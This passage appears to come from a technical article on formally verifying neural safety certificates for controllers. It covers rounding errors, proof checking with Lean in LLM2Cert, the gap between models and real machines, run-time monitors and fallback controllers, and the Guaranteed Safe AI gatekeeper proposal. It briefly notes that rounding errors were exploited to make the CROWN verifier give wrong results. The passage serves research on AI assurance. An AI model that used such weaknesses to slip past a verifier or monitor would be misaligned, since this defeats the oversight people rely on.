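u = (1,000,000 − 2x) − 1,000,000.

In exact arithmetic this is −2x, and V = x² proves that the state converges to 0. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart. If |x| is below 1/64, the bracket rounds to 1,000,000 and the input is 0, so the state drifts away from the origin and ends up hovering about 0.016 from it. This controller is contrived, but a trained network with large biases could have a milder form of the same rounding error.

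### Rounding outwards

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding error by outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimals, ⅓ lies between 0.333 and 0.334, so ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ lies between 0.999 and 1.002, which includes the true value, 1. If the verifier rounded to the nearest value instead, it would get 0.999 and wrongly conclude that the sum is below 1.

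Researchers disagree about which verifiers are safe from rounding errors. Szász and colleagues treat the method behind α,β-CROWN as sound for networks computed in exact real arithmetic, but Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic even in their own calculations. Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors in CROWN, an earlier method on which α,β-CROWN builds, to make it give wrong results, which supports Murray's view. Users of such a verifier should be wary of a bound barely above 0.

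Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed with outward rounding also hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision as the machine running the network and adds numbers in the same fixed order. If the order is unknown or changes from run to run, there is no such guarantee. A small controller on a dedicated chip could meet these conditions more easily than a large network on a graphics processor.

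Murray instead calculates how far rounding can move the network's output and requires that much extra margin. In double precision, this didn't reduce the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified on any of five image classifiers. In single precision, it fell by at most 1.2 percentage points on four of them, and from 36.0% to 27.5% on the fifth. The same idea should work for controllers, but Murray's theory doesn't yet cover activation functions such as tanh, whose calculation involves rounding. The theory would apply to the linear controller in the Fossil 2 pendulum study.

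### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can also output its reasoning, so that a much simpler program can check it. For the system x' = −x, one barrier condition requires x² − 1 to be at most 0 whenever |x| ≤ ½. A short proof is the identity

1 − x² = ¾ + (½ − x)(½ + x),

where both factors in brackets are at least 0. The checker only has to multiply out the brackets, and it doesn't matter how the solver found them. An exact sum-of-squares decomposition is a proof of this kind. Zhou and colleagues note that some neural-network verifiers also produce proofs, but the technique is tied to particular verifiers.

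Another option is to prove the verification program itself correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for a program that certifies image classifiers. The program is written in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a precise statement of what it should do.

This is worth the effort because an earlier program for the same task had bugs that made it wrongly report robustness. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which hardly changes what the network does. A bug then made the program report that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust, but an attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. Another bug made the program certify any output whose entries were all equal.

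The verified program avoids these bugs and calculates with exact fractions, but its proof assumes that the classifier does too. Murray later found false certificates from this program. His own method drops the assumption of exact arithmetic, with proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that implements it is unverified.

### LLM2Cert

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, apply machine-checked proof directly to Lyapunov functions and barriers. Abate, one of Fossil 2's makers, is among them. They use SMT solvers where these work and turn to Lean, another proof assistant, where they don't. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small core program, can confirm every step. The procedure is as follows:

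1. A language model proposes a certificate as a formula, along with a controller if the system needs one.
2. A program derives the exact conditions and tests them at up to 5,000 sampled states.
3. A router sends each condition to SMT solvers or straight to Lean. The solvers have 30 seconds. "Unsatisfiable" settles the condition, and a counterexample goes back to the language model.
4. If the solvers time out or dReal finds only a near-violation, the language model writes a Lean proof. It cannot change the statement, and an audit rejects unfinished proofs and added axioms. Lean's error messages guide up to six attempts.

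The language model has up to five candidates and 40 minutes per system.

One of the systems is

x₁' = x₂ + u₁,  x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

The model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive on the safe side, and the inputs u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). SMT solvers quickly confirmed every condition except the requirement that B rise on the circle where B = 0. Only cvc5 could handle a cosine on an unbounded domain, and it ran out of time.

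Lean accepted the third attempt at a proof. On the circle, the two inputs contribute at least x₁² + x₂² = 1 to the Lie derivative. The terms containing x₁x₂ subtract at most 0.7, and the cosine term is never negative, so the Lie derivative is at least 0.3.

Cao and colleagues assembled a test collection of 105 systems, taking 80 from the literature and adding 25 that are mostly larger or more constrained. They left out 54 of BarrierBench's 100 systems because, in those systems, either the controller cancels the difficult terms or the extra variables add nothing new. LLM2Cert certified 81 of the 105, compared with 57 using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean. It certified 8 of the 14 newly built systems, which have five to ten state variables.

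Lean helped only with non-polynomial systems. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the 81 successful certificates with SMT solvers alone, the solvers confirmed all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40. Lean took nearly ten minutes on average for each certificate that it proved alone, while the solvers took about four seconds.

Most of the 24 failures were attempts that did not finish. In ten, the work in Lean ran out of time, and in six the language model produced no usable candidate before the deadline. In three of the 24, the program also confirmed that the candidate was wrong because it violated a condition.

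Of the 49 systems in this collection that Fossil 2 could handle, it certified 8 under its own conditions, while LLM2Cert certified 38. Only 5 of the 8 passed a recheck under the strict conditions. For the other three, dReal reported a near-violation. It always does so if the check includes the equilibrium, so these certificates may well be valid.

LLM2Cert accepts an SMT solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" without requiring a proof, so a solver bug could let a false certificate through. In the 81 successes, SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions. In a separate run, Lean proved every condition for 64 of the 81 certificates. Those 64 do not depend on any SMT solver, but they still depend on Lean's kernel, the program that writes out the conditions, and the equations the user supplied.

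Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply the property. Their definition of safety explicitly covers a trajectory only until it leaves the domain.

The Lean proofs are also about real numbers, so a deployed controller needs the same margin as before. In the cosine example, the Lie derivative is at least 0.3 and the slope of B on the circle is 2, so the certificate tolerates any error below 0.15 in the state's rate of change. Single-precision rounding in these two inputs would cause an error hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

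## What does a proof about a model say about a real machine or an AI system?

A certificate applies to a machine only if the machine moves as the equations describe. Rounding is a small departure from the equations, with a known limit, but other departures are large enough to make a machine diverge even though its model provably converges.

### A stable controller that diverges

For the system x' = u with the controller u = −30x, the function V = x² has Lie derivative −60x², which proves that every trajectory converges to 0.

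The proof assumes that u follows x at every instant. A digital controller reads the state, computes an input and holds it until the next reading. If it does this every 0.1 seconds, x changes by 0.1 · (−30x) = −3x between readings, so each step multiplies x by −2. A state of 0.01 grows to about 10 within a second.

The controller works if the readings are less than 1/15 of a second apart. With a reading every 0.05 seconds, for example, each step multiplies x by −0.5. The simplest precaution is to certify the sampled system, x(t+1) = −2x(t) or x(t+1) = −0.5x(t), as a discrete-time system. Fossil 2 would find no certificate for x(t+1) = −2x(t), because none exists. But a discrete-time certificate covers the state only at the moments when readings are taken, so a safety claim also needs a limit on how far the state can move between readings.

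Delay has a similar effect. If the controller acts continuously but on a reading that is τ seconds old, the same system is stable only for τ below about 0.052 seconds. The rate of change then depends on a past state, so the current state x no longer determines the future by itself, and a certificate that depends only on x may not be enough.

Wear slowly changes a machine's equations. Suppose x' = x + u and u = −2x, and the motor delivers only a share p of the commanded input. The closed loop is then x' = (1 − 2p)x, so x grows in magnitude once p falls below one half, even though the controller's code hasn't changed since the proof.

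The sets can be wrong too. Suppose a drone has to avoid a pillar with a radius of 0.5 metres, and the user enters the pillar's cross-section as the unsafe set. The state describes the drone's centre, but the rotors extend 0.2 metres from it. A valid barrier may let the centre pass 0.6 metres from the pillar's axis, where the rotors would hit the pillar. No solver can detect this mistake, because the sets are part of the claim it checks.

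### Measuring how wrong the model is

A certificate can allow for model error of a known size (see the section on disturbances), but it is hard to get a bound on the error that holds everywhere.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) shows that measurements alone cannot bound a model's error. Each measurement gives the error at only one state and input. If the error could be anything elsewhere, a sound method that has to give definite answers must either decline to certify or return an arbitrarily wide range of possible trajectories. A Lipschitz bound on the error solves this, but while measurements can disprove such a bound, they can't confirm it at states where nobody has measured.

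Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator. One test case is a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. In the simple model, the robot's position changes every 0.3 seconds by 0.3 times the chosen velocity. At the sampled states and inputs, the network's bound on the difference is at most 0.11 in one direction and 0.08 in the other.

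To cover the points between the samples, the method adds a margin calculated from Lipschitz constants. With the reported constants, the margin is about 0.2, so the total bound can reach 0.31. The robot can move at most 0.3 in one step. Where the bound is that large, a certificate would have to allow for a robot that drives right at full speed and ends up slightly to the left of where it started. Halving the spacing of the samples would halve the margin but require 16 times as many samples, and the original run already took a day and a half. The method also estimates some of its Lipschitz constants from data, and it compares the model with a simulator instead of a real robot.

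### Checking while the machine runs

Proving that a bound holds everywhere takes a lot of computation, and a machine visits only a few of its possible states. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu therefore check a certificate during operation, only around the current state. At each reading, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its inputs. If the region touches the unsafe set, the monitor checks the barrier conditions on the part of the surface B = 0 inside that region. If a condition fails, a fail-safe controller takes over.

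The monitor has to check far enough ahead to leave time for the fail-safe to act. If the readings are 0.1 seconds apart and the fail-safe needs 3 seconds, the monitor must check 3.2 seconds ahead, because one interval passes during the calculation and the result has to hold for a second interval, until the next result is ready.

The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a full check in advance timed out after two hours. The monitor found states where that network broke the barrier conditions. It raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The calculation took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the soundness proof holds only if every step finishes in time, which an average doesn't establish. Henzinger and colleagues also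 warn that a fail-safe may come too late if the system is already close to leaving the certified set.

This monitor can detect a bad certificate but not a bad model, because it uses the model to predict where the system can go. Testing the model requires comparing its predictions with what the real system does. Suppose the model is x' = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.5, and the state is 1. After 0.1 seconds, the model allows any value from 0.857 to 0.952. If a sensor accurate to 0.01 then reads 0.98, the model is wrong, and any assurance based on it can't be relied on. A reading inside the range supports the model but doesn't prove it correct, since the model may still be wrong at states the machine hasn't visited.

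### A controller to fall back on

Switching a machine off isn't always safe, especially in flight, so the machine needs a backup controller with its own proof. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) build a filter around such a controller in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. They train a function V whose certified set, V ≤ 0, contains no unsafe state, and an exact optimisation program verifies that the backup controller always keeps the machine in this set. Any other controller, however opaque, may then drive the machine. Before each step, the filter computes the state that the controller's proposed action would lead to. If V ≤ 0 there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts instead.

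For example, let x(t+1) = x + 0.1u, with V = |x| − 1 and the backup u = −x, which shrinks x by 10% per step. At x = 0.95, the filter blocks the input 1, which would lead to 1.05, and applies the backup instead, which moves the state to 0.855. The filter permits the input 0.4, which leads to 0.99. But if a gust adds 0.02, the state lands at 1.01, outside the certified set, and the proof no longer applies. An engineer who knows that gusts never add more than 0.02 can set the filter to require V ≤ −0.02 at the predicted state.

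Clement and colleagues prove that the filtered system stays safe forever under two main conditions. The system must start in the certified set, and the network that models the machine under its backup controller must match the true dynamics exactly throughout that set. A network fitted to samples will almost never match them exactly.

### Certificates on real machines

Clement and colleagues nevertheless tested their filter on a physical RoboRacer, a small autonomous racing car, on a previously unseen circuit and reported no safety violations. Since the proof covers only the learned model, this is good evidence that the certificate tolerated some difference between the model and the real car.

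Earlier experiments used learned certificates that were less thoroughly proven. In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023), two drones used a learned barrier as a safety filter to avoid a walking robot while staying within communication range. The paper warns that errors in the model may make such a filter unsafe on the real system, though this was "not a major issue" in the flights. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot controllers, notes that these experiments were done without the verification step.

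*GCBF+* (2024) describes flights with a swarm of small Crazyflie drones. The training model treats each drone as a point whose acceleration the controller sets directly every 50 milliseconds. Real drones have to tilt and spin up their rotors before they accelerate as requested. A conventional controller on each drone therefore tracked the requested motion, which made the drone behave more like the model.

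In *Neural Barriers* (2026), Pan, Catellani and colleagues flew a 38-gram drone on a figure-eight course through wind of 7.6 metres per second from three fans. The drone had to stay at least 1 metre from the centres of two obstacles. The barrier is a handwritten formula for this distance, and a neural network learns the flight model's error during flight. Every tenth of a second, the software compares the network's recent predictions with measurements and sets a bound intended to cover 90% of the errors. The controller then chooses an input that satisfies the barrier condition for every error within that bound.

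They ran five trials with each controller:

| Controller | Share of time inside the 1-metre limit | Average distance from the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error bound, no learning | 0.06% | 0.27 |
| Learning with a fixed formula for the error | 53% | 0.06 |
| Network, about 4 seconds of data before first use | 1.43% | 0.18 |
| Network, about 20 seconds of data before first use | 0.38% | 0.16 |
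| Network trained in advance | 0.41% | 0.14 |
| Network trained in advance, then refined | 1.38% | 0.12 |

The network versions all crossed the limit on the real drone, although they never did in simulation. Pan and colleagues write that the approach "guarantees safety at all time", but the guarantee is probabilistic and assumes limits on how fast the dynamics vary, so brief crossings don't refute it. The real flights also used a bound computed directly from noisy measurements, although their theorem requires a wider one. In one simulated test, the wider bound kept the robot 1.10 from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.16 for the tighter one. The plain worst-case controller was the safest in the wind, but it kept further away.

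*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tests a related kind of verified shield on a wheeled indoor robot that followed instructions in ordinary language. The robot never collided in 18 episodes with the shield, while the collision rate without it was 27.8%. It completed its task 61.1% of the time in both cases. With only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee also holds only while the safety sensors are properly calibrated.

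These tests suggest that certificates can still hold under moderate model error, and that whether they do depends on the margin. But the tests used small machines and were too short to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 hours.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same kind of proof to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests can't give enough assurance for AI systems whose failures would be catastrophic, because testers may simply miss the dangerous cases. They ask for three components:

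- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable,
- a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A run of Fossil 2 is a small example of this scheme. The differential equation is the world model, the property and its sets are the specification, and the training loop with its solver is the verifier. Abate co-authored the paper, which cites his work on neural certificates for probabilistic programs as an example of training with provable guarantees.

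Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible forms of each component. The scale for verifiers runs from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Fossil 2's certificates would reach level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure, because their bound is zero. Fossil 2 ranks lower on the other two scales. Handwritten specifications of limited properties are at level 3 out of 7. The paper puts handmade world models at level 4 or 5 out of 5, but it defines level 4 as a model formally verified against the laws of physics. A typical engineer's equation fits level 3 better, since that level requires only an audit by human experts.

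As described above, the proposal also calls for software that watches for signs that the world model is inaccurate and hands over to a trustworthy backup. For a self-driving car, the backup would guarantee fewer safety rules but rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The developers could also limit each proof to a short period, after which the system has to pass a new check or move to a safe state.

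### What ARIA funds

Dalrymple was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body that has put £59 million into a programme on these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists two projects that are directly about certificates. Abate leads SAINT, a project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. Mirco Giacobbe leads a project at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, the notation for requirements with several stages.

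The programme began in 2024 to show that the most advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system's outputs through only if they passed verification, and the programme hoped to build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only in this way. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning branch and moved its £18 million to tools that AI agents can use to produce formal proofs. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

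That choice suits the method, because the gap between model and reality is much smaller for software. A program's code already describes exactly what it should do, whereas a drone's equations only approximate how it flies. Hardware can still behave in ways the proof didn't account for, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into through the physical properties of the chips.

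The new plan still includes neural certificates, which Ammann describes as a promising alternative where a conventional proof may be out of reach, such as for a neural network that controls a power grid. AI would find the certificate and a small trusted program would check it, which should take far less computation than finding it. In Fossil 2's tests, however, the solver that checked the certificates often took far longer than the training. Checking is quick when a certificate comes with a short algebraic proof, as a sum of squares does, but a neural network alone doesn't come with one.

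The thesis also lists physical systems such as energy and transport as later goals. For these systems, it proposes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex and chaotic for any model to be accurate enough, in which case a proof about the model would be worth little. Human behaviour makes the problem worse, and they doubt that a model of it could be both highly accurate and understandable.

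One answer is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is correct, but it requires a very small ε when there are many steps. A drone that updates its controls every 0.1 seconds takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With ε = 0.0001, the guaranteed probability for that hour is below 3%. To reach 99%, ε has to be about one in 3.6 million. Even if the steps were independent, establishing that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 hours of test flight without a mismatch between the model and the drone.

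For people, the paper suggests nondeterminism, which means that the model includes everything a person might do and the proof has to cover all of it, as with a bounded disturbance. If people may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, an indoor robot that stops within 0.2 seconds needs to allow for 0.4 metres of human movement, which is practical. A car that takes 3 seconds to stop has to allow for 6 metres in every direction around each pedestrian. The proof would still be valid, but the car could hardly drive down a shopping street.

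Another reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. But this doesn't show that the models certificates need are possible, because a model inside an AI system may predict well without being something a solver can handle or an expert can audit.

The paper's best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If the model states a limit on wind speed, engineers can compare it with measurements, debate it and monitor the wind in flight. A long record of successful tests also depends on the wind, but testing doesn't require anyone to specify how.

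The systems verified so far are small, which favours the narrow version of the proposal. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) includes a proof for a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, modelled with six state variables. Verification took under three minutes, compared with 1.1 hours for an earlier method. When the controller had to work from incomplete measurements, the best time was 0.8 hours. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the main check for a planar drone took between one and two hours on an ordinary processor and five to eight minutes on a graphics processor. A drone that can move in all directions has about 12 state variables, and modelling wind, battery charge or delay would add more.

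The proofs for dozens of interacting machines depend on the machines being nearly alike. Some of the cars that Zhou and colleagues certified had human drivers, but each driver appears in the proof only as a rule for responding to nearby cars. That may be enough to show that a traffic jam won't build up, but the proof doesn't cover a driver who stops following the rule, for example by falling asleep.

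For a single machine with a few well-understood variables, then, the objection is mostly a reason to measure errors and leave a margin for them, but it still applies to an AI system that acts through conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the listener's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A neural certificate needs a formula for how the state changes and a set of unsafe states, and nobody can yet write down either for such a chatbot.
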